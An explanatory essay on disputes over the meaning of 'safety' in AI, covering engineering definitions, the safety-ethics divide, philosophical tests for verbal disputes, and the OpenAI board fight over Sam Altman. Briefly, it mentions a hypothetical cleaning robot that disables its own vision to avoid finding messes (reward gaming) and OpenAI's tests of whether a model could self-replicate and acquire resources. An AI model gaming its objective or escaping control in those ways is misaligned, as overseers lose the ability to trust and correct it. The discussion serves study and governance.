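# How the word "safety" is contested in AI company disputes, and whether safety claims can be made checkable

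## What do people mean by "safety" when they talk about AI?

AI safety is the field of research, company practice and public policy that aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. People in the field disagree about which harms it covers and who should judge whether a system is safe enough. The disagreement matters outside universities because people in the AI industry now cite safety as the reason for their largest decisions, including opposite ones. Since 2023 they have cited it for dismissing a chief executive and for reinstating him, and for refusing a military contract and for signing one. A safety claim is any statement that a system, a decision or an organisation is safe, unsafe, safer than another or acting for the sake of safety. What the claim commits the speaker to depends on what they mean by "safety".

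A handful of companies make most of these claims. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes Claude. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes Gemini, and Meta, which owns Facebook, develops its own models. Outside evaluators test some of these models. METR, an American non-profit, measures what they can do without human help, and the UK's AI Security Institute (the AI Safety Institute until 2025) tests them for the British government. All four companies publish a frontier safety framework, a policy that sets out which capabilities the company treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review that over 100 independent experts helped write.

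### The engineers' definition

Critics of the AI companies often start from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, which two international standards bodies wrote for people who draft technical standards. It defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard is a potential source of harm.

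On this definition, the claim "this product is safe" is incomplete until someone specifies a hazard, its probability, its severity and an accepted limit. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf gives the example of a language model producing text that encodes bias in ways that harm some groups or favour others. Khlaaf rates the severity as critical, because such text might lead to physical or mental injury to several people, and the likelihood as occasional, between one in a thousand and one in ten. The example doesn't set an accepted limit, and until someone decides how much of this harm a society will tolerate, nobody can say whether the model is safe.

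The public tends to hear "safe" as "protected from all hazards", which ISO/IEC call a misunderstanding because every product carries some risk. They advise drafters to drop "safe" and "safety" as adjectives wherever they add nothing and to name the objective instead, such as "protective helmet" for "safety helmet" and "slip resistant floor-covering" for "safe floor-covering". An AI company that followed this advice would seldom call a model safe, but might say that it refuses requests for nerve agent recipes, which outsiders could at least test.

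The guide also expects designers to plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", so a manufacturer cannot escape responsibility by pointing out that customers ignored the manual. It calls for the tolerable level of risk to be reviewed when better technology makes a lower risk affordable, and it allows cost-effectiveness to count in setting that level. A 2023 entry for *safety* in Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, adds that intolerable risk should be defined case by case. The engineers' definition has itself changed since ISO/IEC (1990), which had "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". The definition is stricter than everyday speech, but it leaves the limit to society without saying which body decides on society's behalf, and this is where AI disputes are sharpest.

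### The senses in use in AI

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), one of the papers that set the field's early technical agenda, used the word "safety" narrowly. It focused on accidents, which it defined as unintended and harmful behaviour arising from poor design. Its running example is an office-cleaning robot. If its designers reward the robot only for moving a box across the room, it will probably knock over a vase in its way, because the objective doesn't mention the vase. If they reward it for an office free of messes, it might disable its own vision so that it doesn't find any. The paper supported work on privacy, security and fairness but treated these as separate problems. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), later researchers matched three of the accident categories to real cases to look for difficulties that the original scheme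 had missed.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and follow the values its developers intend. Many AI researchers treat it as the core of safety, or as the same thing. Khlaaf objects with an example from self-driving cars. "The car shall get into the correct lane for its turn" is a requirement that states what the designers want. "The car shall not cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user to brake, speed up or swerve beyond a set limit" is a safety requirement. A car could cause a crash by satisfying the first. So a system that does exactly what its makers intend can be unsafe if they intended something harmful or overlooked a danger to other people.

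In the companies' frameworks, safety mostly means preventing catastrophic risk, the risk of very large harm such as mass deaths. The main risks they list are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI. OpenAI, for instance, studies whether a model could survive, copy itself and acquire the resources to keep running, as *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) describes. Passing that test would not show that a model treats loan applicants fairly.

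Other people count harm of any size. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has chapters on cyberattacks and loss of control, but also on unreliable output, the labour market and human autonomy. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical example from hospitals, where speech-to-text tools that transcribe consultations have put imagined treatments and racial commentary into patients' records. A doctor could act on a false entry, even though nobody attacked the system and no catastrophe followed.

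In consumer products, "safety" has a sense borrowed from social media, where "trust and safety" teams protect users from harmful people and content. An example is a filter that blocks sexual material in a child's messages to a chatbot and in the chatbot's replies. This sense is close to the engineers' usage, because ISO/IEC count age among the things that make a consumer vulnerable and expect designers to foresee how children will behave.

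Security is protection against hostile or unauthorised action. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes it from safety by intent. Suppose Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, lets Bob detect accidental corruption. But an attacker could alter the message and recompute the checksum, so detecting deliberate changes requires a code that depends on a secret key. Similarly, a self-driving car might be safe in ordinary traffic but vulnerable to remote hacking.

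Not everyone uses intent to separate safety from security. For Khlaaf, safety means protecting the surroundings from the system, and security means the reverse. Singhal asks whose standard applies, so that safety is judged against the risk a society will tolerate and security against a policy the system's owner writes. If a user tricks a chatbot into explaining how to grow a dangerous pathogen, the test of intent makes this a security failure because the trick is deliberate. Khlaaf's test makes it a safety failure because the system harms people outside it. On Singhal's account, blocking the user is security if the company's only standard is its own usage policy, even though blocking may save lives. Most of what the frameworks call safety is open to the same dispute.

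### The concept people state and the concept they use

In the widest sense of the term, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) call the Safety Conception in *What Is AI Safety?*, research counts as AI safety if, and only if, its purpose is to prevent or reduce harm from building and using AI. This includes work on bias, privacy and misinformation as well as bioterrorism. It excludes work that is mostly about something other than reducing harm, such as whether a government may legitimately use an algorithm at all, justice for people whom AI has already harmed, or new forms of political representation.

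They borrow a distinction from the philosopher Sally Haslanger between a group's manifest concept, which its members think they are applying, and its operative concept, which actually determines how they classify cases. Their main claim is that the field's manifest concept of AI safety is close to the Safety Conception, while its operative concept is often the "Catastrophic Conception", which limits the field mainly to very large harms from future systems.

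Harding and Kirk-Giannini's evidence is largely textual. Wikipedia's article on AI safety opens with accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then gives special weight to existential risk. An influential 2021 paper by researchers at Berkeley, Google and OpenAI defines the field as making the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, then emphasises "long-term and long-tail risks". The AI Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers discuss their work, cites the danger that misaligned AI poses to civilisation as the reason it exists. Harding and Kirk-Giannini selected these passages well, but a defender of the field could answer with others.

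In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5% of accepted papers to 6.4%. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the AI ethics papers. Part of that gap comes from the method, because the models gave each paper one label and used a definition of safety built around misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. A study of discrimination would almost automatically be labeled ethics. The words researchers chose for their own papers are more telling. Of 254 papers focused on race, 3 described racial harm in safety terms. Similarly, most of the companies' frameworks have no trigger for discriminatory harm, though Silva and Oduro found exceptions at the chipmaker NVIDIA and the Canadian developer Cohere.

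Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that 83.1% of collaborations across 6,442 papers stayed inside either the safety camp or the ethics camp. The split is real but less complete than that figure suggests, since about half of the authors with two or more papers had keywords from both camps in their work.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the field should apply the broad concept of safety it professes. Most technical safety research involves experiments on existing models and has no special connection to catastrophe. Hate speech and bomb-making instructions both come from what was in a language model's training text, and separating the two hides this common cause. A community that ranks projects by how much harm they prevent should also prevent more harm than one that rules out some projects in advance because of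 the size of the harm they address. A narrow definition also lets developers talk about safety while resisting regulation of the harms it leaves out.

They anticipate the worry that work on preventing catastrophe would then lose out. They reply that it would lose only its automatic priority and will still come first if it really prevents the most harm, though they suspect that it won't come first.

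The explanatory argument is the better of the two. The practical one compares an ideal broad community, which ranks every project correctly, with narrow communities that are assumed to be biased, so the broad community wins almost by construction. Real funders and companies rank projects badly. They may neglect a rare disaster that has no victims yet, and a separate label can protect work on it. Roytburg and Miller report the rival complaints that result. Ethics researchers accuse the safety side of diverting money and attention from people AI is harming now, and engineers answer that calls for justice or inclusivity often give them nothing definite to build. A broad definition also makes public argument harder, because almost any company can truthfully claim to be working on safety if preventing any harm counts.

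### The charge of "safety revisionism"

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue for a stricter definition of "safety", whereas Harding and Kirk-Giannini want a broader one. Khlaaf and Myers West both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. They accuse AI companies and safety organisations of "safety revisionism", by which they mean adopting the terms of safety engineering, which imply rigour, while replacing the standards behind those terms with weaker ones.

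They argue that "safety" itself has come to mean alignment, or the absence of dangerous capabilities, when it should mean controlling hazards in a particular setting. In cybersecurity, "red-teaming" is a staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect and resist an intruder. In AI it usually means prompting a model until it produces something harmful and then adjusting the model, which shows little about how a hospital or an army would cope with the finished system. They make the same complaint about the "safety case", a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use.

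The dispute over the word "safety" is also about who should decide how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West cite Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found the mathematical study of risk. Starr thought that in a democracy technologists should only measure a risk, and society's decision-makers should settle how much of it to accept. AI developers now do both. Singhal gives the example of Meta's framework, which allows the company to go ahead only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels" but lets the company decide what is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West worry most about military buyers, who may hear a familiar term and assume that the checks they associate with it have been done. They argue that this could happen, but do not document a purchase in which it did.

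The charge fits some terms better than others. "Red-teaming" and "safety case" had settled professional meanings before AI companies adopted them. "AI safety" has a separate history. Lin and colleagues trace it to discussions in the mid-2000s about keeping hypothetical superintelligent machines beneficial to humanity, so its users did not simply take an engineering term and weaken its meaning. The complaint about authority applies to all these terms, because a company that sets its own limit and then reports staying within it has not shown safety in the sense of Guide 51.

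The developers' side replies that the older methods need information that general-purpose AI does not supply. An engineer can look up how often a given valve fails and knows which pipe it will sit in, whereas the same AI model may draft a letter and give medical advice on the same day. A model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn. Its behaviour comes from training and is encoded in "inscrutable weights", the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, and for this reason *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) holds that ordinary software safety methods are not enough on their own. Khlaaf grants much of this. She writes that tolerable risk is hard to set for such systems because nobody can yet quantify their novel failures, and that many techniques for checking conventional software do not carry over.

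She draws the opposite conclusion, that if nobody can assess a model for every conceivable use, developers should assess it for each specific use and state the conditions under which their safety claim holds. Aviation regulators do not certify a generic aircraft, and a car that drives itself safely on a motorway in clear weather is not therefore approved for city streets in snow. This seems right for a medical transcription tool or a military targeting aid, and the generality of the underlying model is a poor excuse for not assessing those uses.

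Failure records help less with catastrophic risk. Nobody has one for AI systems escaping human control on a large scale, and collecting one would mean waiting for the disasters. Developers can instead test what a model is capable of. A model that cannot help anyone make a pathogen is not a danger in that respect, regardless of who uses it or why. Once a model has the capability, the developer has to argue that its guardrails, the technical or contractual limits on what the model will do, reduce the risk enough, which requires somebody to set a limit on acceptable risk.

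## When both sides claim safety, what are they disagreeing about?

Two people who have read the same test results can still disagree about whether a model is safe to release. They may mean different things by "safe", or differ over facts such as how likely the model is to hurt anyone. They may also agree on the facts but not on how much risk is tolerable, or object to who is making the decision. Most disputes mix these four disagreements, and evidence that would settle one often doesn't settle the others. For example, a better measurement of the risk won't persuade someone who thinks a company shouldn't set the limit.

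### A test for each kind

The test for meaning comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, who calls a dispute verbal when people disagree about a sentence only because they disagree about what a word in it means (*Verbal Disputes*, 2011). In a classic example from William James, a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and the question is whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being behind it at some point, which he never is. The disagreement ends once someone points out these two senses.

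James gave two definitions, but people often can't define the words they use, and Chalmers's method doesn't require them to. Both sides stop using the disputed word and its obvious synonyms, then say what they still disagree about. If they can name a disagreement that was part of the original dispute, they were arguing about more than a word. People who argue over Pluto may have little left to say without the word "planet", but people who argue over whether O.J. Simpson is a murderer still disagree about whether he attacked his ex-wife with a knife.

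For Chalmers, a remaining disagreement is part of the original one if settling it, whichever way, would lead reasonable people to settle the original too. A similar test helps identify what the two sides still disagree about once they stop using the word "safe". If they would reach the same verdict given the same estimate of the risk, they were disagreeing about fact, but if they would still differ over whether to go ahead, they disagree about how much risk is tolerable. The test for authority keeps the decision the same and changes who makes it. A critic who would accept a regulator's decision to release a model, but not the same decision from the company's executives, is objecting to the executives' authority. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was partly about authority, because each side thought it should decide how the military may use a model.

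Whether a dispute over "This model is safe" is verbal or factual depends on who is arguing. Agreement can also be merely verbal, since two companies that both promise to put safety first may have promised different things.

The method can fail through what Chalmers calls vocabulary exhaustion. If a language's only moral word were "good", banning that word would leave people unable to state a real moral disagreement. He thinks this is rare in English and affects only very basic concepts, but safety disputes can come close to it. Once "safe", "acceptable" and "tolerable" are banned, a critic may be able to say only that the company ought not to release the model. "Ought" is hard to break down any further, yet the disagreement is real. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* also points out that anyone who accuses careful philosophers of having a merely verbal dispute takes on a heavy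 burden of proof. The same standard should apply to disputes between safety researchers.

### An invented example

In an invented case, a company has finished a model that would carry a 2% risk of serious harm each year if released. If the company holds it back, there is a probability q that a rival fills the gap with a model that carries a 3% risk; otherwise there is no risk. The tolerable limit is 1% a year. Mara, who works at the company, says releasing the model is unsafe. Her colleague Tom says it is the safe thing to do.

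Mara compares the 2% with the limit and finds it twice as high. Tom compares release with holding back. Holding back leaves a risk of 3% × q, because the harm can then come only from the rival's model. So release is safer only if 3% × q is more than 2%, or q is above two thirds.

| Chance that the rival fills the gap (q) | Risk if the company releases | Risk if it holds back | Safer choice | Is the safer choice within 1%? |
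| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 2% | 0.6% | Hold back | Yes |
| 50% | 2% | 1.5% | Hold back | No |
| 90% | 2% | 2.7% | Release | No |

If q is 90%, Mara and Tom are both right, and this part of their disagreement is about what "safe" means. Without that word, Mara would say that release carries a risk above 1%, and Tom would say that it carries less risk than holding back. Each could accept the other's claim. Chalmers suggests giving each meaning its own subscript in such cases: release is not safe₁ (within the limit), but it is safe₂ (less risky than the alternative).

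The value of q is a question of fact. Suppose Mara puts it at 50% and Tom at 90%. They could look at how far behind the rival is, whether it has enough chips, and what it did the last time another company waited. But q describes what would happen if the company held back. Once the company releases the model, nobody will find out, so Tom could be badly wrong about q and never learn it.

Now suppose they agree that q is 90%. Mara may still oppose release because she thinks no company should expose the public to a risk above 1%, whatever its rivals do. Tom may reply that 1% is too strict when holding back still leaves the public facing a 2.7% risk. They now disagree about what the limit should be and what it should apply to, which measuring q can't settle. Holding back always meets a limit that covers only the company's own conduct, but it breaches a limit on the total risk to the public once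 q is above one third.

Mara may also dispute the company's authority to choose the 1% limit. She might accept a limit of 2.5% from a parliament but reject it from the company's board, which stands to make money from the release. She could make the same complaint about q, since the company also estimates it.

### Does safety require being at the frontier?

Tom's reasoning about one release, applied to a whole strategy, becomes the argument that safety requires being at the frontier, which means building models about as capable as anyone's. A company making this argument says roughly that somebody will build these models anyway, and that it is more careful than whoever would take its place. It adds that having such models lets it study their dangers and gives it a say in the rules, and concludes that the world is safer if it builds them.

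The argument depends heavily on the company's claim to be more careful than its rival. If r is the company's risk and s is the rival's, release is safer only if the probability q is greater than r/s. If the rival's model is no more dangerous than the company's, r/s is at least 1 and no probability is high enough. If the company's risk is 2%, q has to be above 91% when the rival's risk is 2.2%, but only above 10% when the rival's risk is 20%. Anyone who thinks their rivals are reckless will therefore find the argument convincing, and any company can think this of its rivals. Suppose two companies each put their own risk at 2% and the other's at 3%, and each is sure that the other will go ahead unless it releases first. Both will release, although at least one of them is wrong about who is more careful.

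The example also favors Tom because it assumes that the company's release stops the rival from releasing. Suppose instead that the rival would still have a 30% chance of releasing its model. With q at 90%, holding back leaves a risk of 2.7%, while releasing now leaves about 2.9% (the company's 2% plus 30% of 3%). Releasing helps only to the extent that it makes the rival less likely to release, and it could make the rival more likely to do so by showing what is possible. The benefits of research and influence might outweigh the added risk, but a company that relies on them should say how large it thinks they are.

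A comparison also sets no upper limit on risk. If the company's risk were 20% and the rival's 30%, release would still be safer whenever q was above two thirds. Mara's limit would forbid that release. But someone who looks only at the limit will ignore a rival who is certain to do something worse. Tom's comparison can justify a particular release if he can support the figures, but it is a poor reason for having no limit.

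### Why people keep fighting over the word

Mara and Tom could drop the word "safe" and argue about q, the limit and the board. People in real disputes seldom do this, because the word has consequences. Chalmers accepts that some verbal disputes matter for this reason. People respond differently to an act if it counts as torture, and the meaning of one word can decide whether someone has broken a contract. Harding and Kirk-Giannini similarly argue that where people draw the boundary of AI safety research affects who counts as an expert and who gets a hearing in public debate.

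In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, Plunkett and Sundell (2013) call this kind of argument a metalinguistic negotiation. People use a word in competing ways and so argue, usually implicitly, about how everyone should use it. In one of their examples, Oscar and Callie are cooking chili. Oscar says it's spicy and Callie says it isn't. They have both tasted it and agree on what it tastes like. They are negotiating the threshold for "spicy", which matters because cooks tend to stop adding spice once they've called a dish spicy.

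The same thing happens with more serious words. One person says that waterboarding is torture, using the United Nations' definition, which covers severe suffering inflicted to punish or get information. Another denies it, using a former US Justice Department definition that requires pain as intense as that accompanying death, organ failure or permanent damage to a significant bodily function. Each statement is true under the speaker's own definition, but the speakers still disagree about which definition should govern the treatment of prisoners.

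"Safe" fits this account well. Like "spicy", it needs a threshold, and a company that has called a model safe will find the model easier to release. The main difficulty is that the account seems to make it too easy for a safety claim to be true. If Oscar and Callie can each speak truly by their own threshold, a company could make "our model is safe" true by adopting a threshold that the model already meets.

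Plunkett and Sundell contrast the chili with a case in which a visitor asks what counts as tall locally, and someone points to a man at a party and says that he is tall. The community already has a standard for tallness, so the speaker can be wrong about it. This contrast suggests that "safe" works the same way when a law or contract sets the limit, and a company over the limit makes a false claim if it calls its model safe in that sense. When nobody has set a limit, the company is proposing one, and others can reject it.

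Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, argued that some concepts, such as art, democracy and social justice, inevitably lead to endless disputes about their proper use, even though each side has respectable arguments. He imagined a game similar to skittles, with no points or referees, in which one team bowls for speed and another for direction. The champions are whichever team has played best, and each team's supporters believe that their team has.

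Gallie set seven conditions for a concept of this kind:

1. It credits someone with a valued achievement.
2. The achievement is complex.
3. People can describe it in rival ways, by ranking its parts differently.
4. What counts as the achievement can change with circumstances in ways that nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others contest its use of the word, and has some grasp of their criteria.
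6. All sides recognise the authority of an exemplar, an original model that they are trying to live up to.
7. Competition between them plausibly helps to sustain or develop what the exemplar achieved.

"Safety" meets the first five fairly well. Calling a system safe is usually a way of praising it. People give different weight to the likelihood of harm, its severity and who suffers it, and new capabilities keep changing what safety requires. Those who argue over the word generally know that others use it differently.

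Safety does badly on the last two conditions. Many political movements claim inspiration from the French Revolution, which gives democracy something like a common exemplar. Critics of AI companies take their exemplar from aviation and other safety engineering, whereas alignment research grew out of discussions about superintelligent machines. It is also unclear whether competition helps, because companies that compete to be known as safe are also competing to release models. Gallie accepted that rivalry over a concept might frustrate the activity the concept was meant to encourage.

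This failure matters because Gallie added those two conditions to answer the most serious objection to his idea, which is that a supposedly contested concept may be a confusing word for two different things. In his sports analogy, the supporters would be deluded in thinking that their teams are playing the same game. He replied that they are playing the same game if every team's style descends from the same exemplar. That reply is weak for AI safety because, by Gallie's own standard, being within a limit and being less risky than the alternative look like two concepts that people should separate, as Chalmers would. People may never agree on the right limit, but a parliament can set a speed limit without anyone agreeing on what safety is.

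Charles Stevenson (1938) was more interested in how people win such contests. *Persuasive Definitions* describes definitions that give a familiar word a new descriptive meaning while keeping its emotional force, with the "conscious or unconscious purpose" of redirecting people's attitudes. Stevenson imagined a community in which "cultured" meant widely read and acquainted with the arts, and had become high praise. Someone who cares more about imagination then announces that the true meaning of "culture" is imaginative sensitivity. If the others accept this, they start to admire a different quality. Stevenson treated the words "true" and "real" as warning signs. "Real safety means having the most careful company in the lead" would be an example, since it builds Tom's conclusion into the definition. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies of doing much the same with engineering terms, which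 they call "safety revisionism".

"Safety" is an attractive word to redefine, since hardly anybody is against it. But the label "persuasive definition" fits good redefinitions as well as bad ones. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also openly argue for changing how people use the term "AI safety". Stevenson warned that pointing out persuasion does not necessarily condemn it. He discussed critics who called Alexander Pope "not a poet". They were denying Pope an honour, but they may also have been pointing out a real difference between his work and Shakespeare's or Milton's. Similarly, calling Tom's use of "safe" persuasive doesn't show that he is wrong. His use draws attention to what happens if the company waits, which Mara's leaves out.

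### Why a motive doesn't settle the claim

Tom's reason for saying that release is safer may be that he has studied the rival and believes that q is 90%, or that his bonus depends on the release. These look alike from outside, since he would use the same words and figures in both cases. He may not know which reason moves him, because people easily believe what suits them. Mara's motives are equally hard to see, since she might be worried about the public or might want to block a rival manager's project. Gallie observed that people usually dismiss endless practical disputes as conflicts of interest in which the arguments are rationalisation or special pleading, but he thought this was sometimes wrong.

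Tom's behaviour gives some evidence of whether he is sincere. If he used the same method last year and concluded that the company should wait, even though waiting was against his interests, he is probably sincere. If his estimate of q goes up whenever a release is due, he probably isn't. But a calculating company can accept a small loss to look principled, and a sincere one can change its estimate because the rival has caught up.

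People can often judge the claim without settling the motive. Plunkett and Sundell separate the topic of an argument from people's reasons for having it. In their example, Martha and George have to decide which car to buy, so they argue about whether Subarus are good cars, but the topic is still Subarus. Tom's bonus may explain why he brings up the rival, but it has no effect on what the rival would do. A motive is a reason to check a claim, and it matters most when listeners have only the speaker's word for it. If outsiders can repeat the test that produced the 2% figure, they needn't care much why the company ran it. They can't test q that way, so Tom's bonus is a good reason to ask someone else to estimate it.

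## How did every side in the fights over who controls OpenAI claim safety?

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. Its founders, including Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, said they would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person at most mental work, for the benefit of humanity. Since then, a group of senior staff has broken away, the board has tried and failed to remove the chief executive, the company has restructured to attract investors, and one of the founders has sued. In each dispute, the opposing sides all said their own course was safer.

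Seven senior people left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, saying that a company building ever larger models should have safety research at its centre. One of them, Dario Amodei, had taken the cautious side in an earlier quarrel. In February 2018 Musk told OpenAI's staff that he was leaving to pursue AGI elsewhere, and fast, because he feared what others would do with it. Josh Achiam, who worked there, objected that racing was unsafe, and Musk called him a jackass. Achiam told this story in court in 2026, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, a local station's running notes from the trial. He added that Amodei had given him a golden trophy in the shape of a jackass, inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety". Amodei now runs Anthropic, one of the main competitors in that race. Its reason for competing is similar to Musk's in 2018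 and to the one Tom gave for releasing his company's model, that somebody will build this, so it had better be somebody careful.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

By 2023 the non-profit's board controlled a profit-making subsidiary in which Microsoft had invested $13 billion. Investors had no seats on the board. *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps* (MacLellan, 2023) described the board's job as preventing an AI apocalypse, not protecting shareholders. On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. The four were Sutskever, who was also OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Their public statement said that Altman had not been consistently candid with them and that they had lost confidence in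 him, but it gave no examples and no safety reason.

The leading theory, MacLellan wrote, was that the board fired Altman because it thought he was selling OpenAI's inventions faster than the company could make them safe. Two denials came out within days. Managers told employees in a company message that the dismissal was not about "safety, or security/privacy practices" but about a breakdown in communications. Emmett Shear, whom the board had just hired as interim chief executive, wrote that it had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety", as Fortune (2023) reported. Shear is the better witness, since he had talked to the directors before taking the job, whereas the managers had not made the decision. But he denied only a *specific* disagreement, and a director might distrust Altman on safety in general without being able to name a model that he should have held back.

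Nearly all of OpenAI's employees then signed an open letter calling on the board to resign and to reinstate Altman and Brockman. They warned that they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. The letter cited the company's work on AI safety as one of the things at stake, and complained that the directors had told executives that letting the company be destroyed would be "consistent with the mission". The staff took this as proof that the board was unfit. But the directors' statement could well be true of an organisation whose stated duty is to humanity, because the mission would be better served without the company if its collapse left the world with less dangerous AI.

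Some people signed for reasons of safety. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified in 2026 that she signed partly for such reasons. One possible reason is that Microsoft had no non-profit board to answer to, so moving the same researchers and much the same technology there would have removed a check on both. Sutskever signed three days after voting for the dismissal. He testified that he had wanted to keep the company from being destroyed, Fortune (2026) reported. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, also signed. She told the court that OpenAI had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", using a phrase that frontier safety frameworks reserve for mass deaths.

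The directors gave way on 21 November and agreed to rehire Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), which Toner had co-written a month earlier, was part of the background. It is about costly signals, which are promises or actions that the sender can't fake or abandon without a serious loss. Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, until after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and so gave up an early lead. The paper treated this as a costly signal of restraint, and suggested that ChatGPT's launch had pushed competitors to cut corners. Altman objected to Toner, a director, criticising the company in print. Toner later said that Altman had lied to other directors to get her off the board. Altman told the court that he had not been trying to deceive them and spoke of "misunderstandings".

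The paper's idea can help us judge whether the people involved were sincere. Dismissing a popular chief executive put the whole company at risk, and the directors stood to gain nothing obvious from it, so they probably believed what they said about him. Signing the letter was a much weaker signal. Many employees had stakes in OpenAI that would have lost most of their value if the company collapsed, which gave them a reason to sign regardless of their views on safety. But a costly signal is useful only if people can tell what it means, and the directors explained so little that the public could see they were serious but not what their concerns were.

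### Is a false report about a safety check a safety concern?

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the review, which attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust. According to the summary, the dismissal "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", or out of concerns about the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors, customers and partners. The summary also stated that the directors had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It did not explain what caused the loss of trust, as Gerut (2024) pointed out in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*.

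OpenAI has since cited this finding when former directors bring up safety. A finding in the same summary that gets less attention is that the 17 November statement accurately gave the directors' reason for firing Altman, which was that he had not been candid. WilmerHale's conclusion left open what he had not been candid about.

Members of the old and new boards argued over this in *The Economist* in May 2024. *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*, by Kachwala at Reuters, reported both articles. Toner and McCauley stood by Altman's dismissal because they thought the board's job was to supervise the company independently and keep it to its public-interest mission. They saw the later departures of safety-minded staff as a bad sign. The serving directors replied with the WilmerHale finding, and said they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of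 almost daily contact. Their experience is some evidence about Altman in 2024 but poor evidence about 2022 and 2023, because a chief executive who has just lost his job for withholding information has a strong reason to be open with the next board.

Details that have come out since then do involve safety procedures. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises reporting by Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal*, says Altman told the board at a meeting in the winter of 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, the language model OpenAI was about to launch. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. Murati testified that Altman once told her, wrongly, that the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*.

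The best-documented case is the release of GPT-4 in India. Microsoft tested the model there in 2022 through its search engine, Bing, on people who didn't know they were using it. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises an investigation by *The New Yorker*, which found that the test bypassed the joint safety board and that Microsoft went ahead against OpenAI's advice. Campbell also testified that the model reached the public before OpenAI's internal safety review. According to Hagey, Altman did not tell the directors. If *The New Yorker* is right, Microsoft was mainly responsible for skipping the review, and the complaint against Altman is that he kept quiet about it.

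None of these accounts identifies anyone in India whom the model harmed, so someone who takes "safety" to mean whether a product is dangerous could say that nothing unsafe happened. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers hired as an expert on non-profits, rejected this reasoning at the trial. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, asked him to assume that Altman had released another model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer answered that a board cannot accept that, even if the model turns out to be safe (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). He was paid $1,500 an hour and was giving an opinion on assumed facts, but the point doesn't depend on his authority. An airline manager who falsely tells the directors that an aircraft was inspected has created a safety problem even if it lands without trouble, because the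 directors can no longer tell which aircraft are sound.

This also follows from the engineers' definition of safety. OpenAI's directors couldn't measure the risk themselves and depended on Altman to tell them what the reviewers had found. McCauley said in her deposition that the non-profit structure worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, and she expected the stakes for AI safety to get much higher. If she was right about the stakes, it made sense to insist on the procedure while the cases were still harmless.

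So misleading a board about safety reviews is a safety concern, though WilmerHale's phrase "product safety" is narrow enough to exclude it. That doesn't mean the directors dismissed Altman because of it. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Some of the pattern had nothing to do with safety. For instance, the directors were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. In a 2023 memo to the board, Sutskever accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and complained of lost trust and productivity. A board might well dismiss the head of any company over such a memo.

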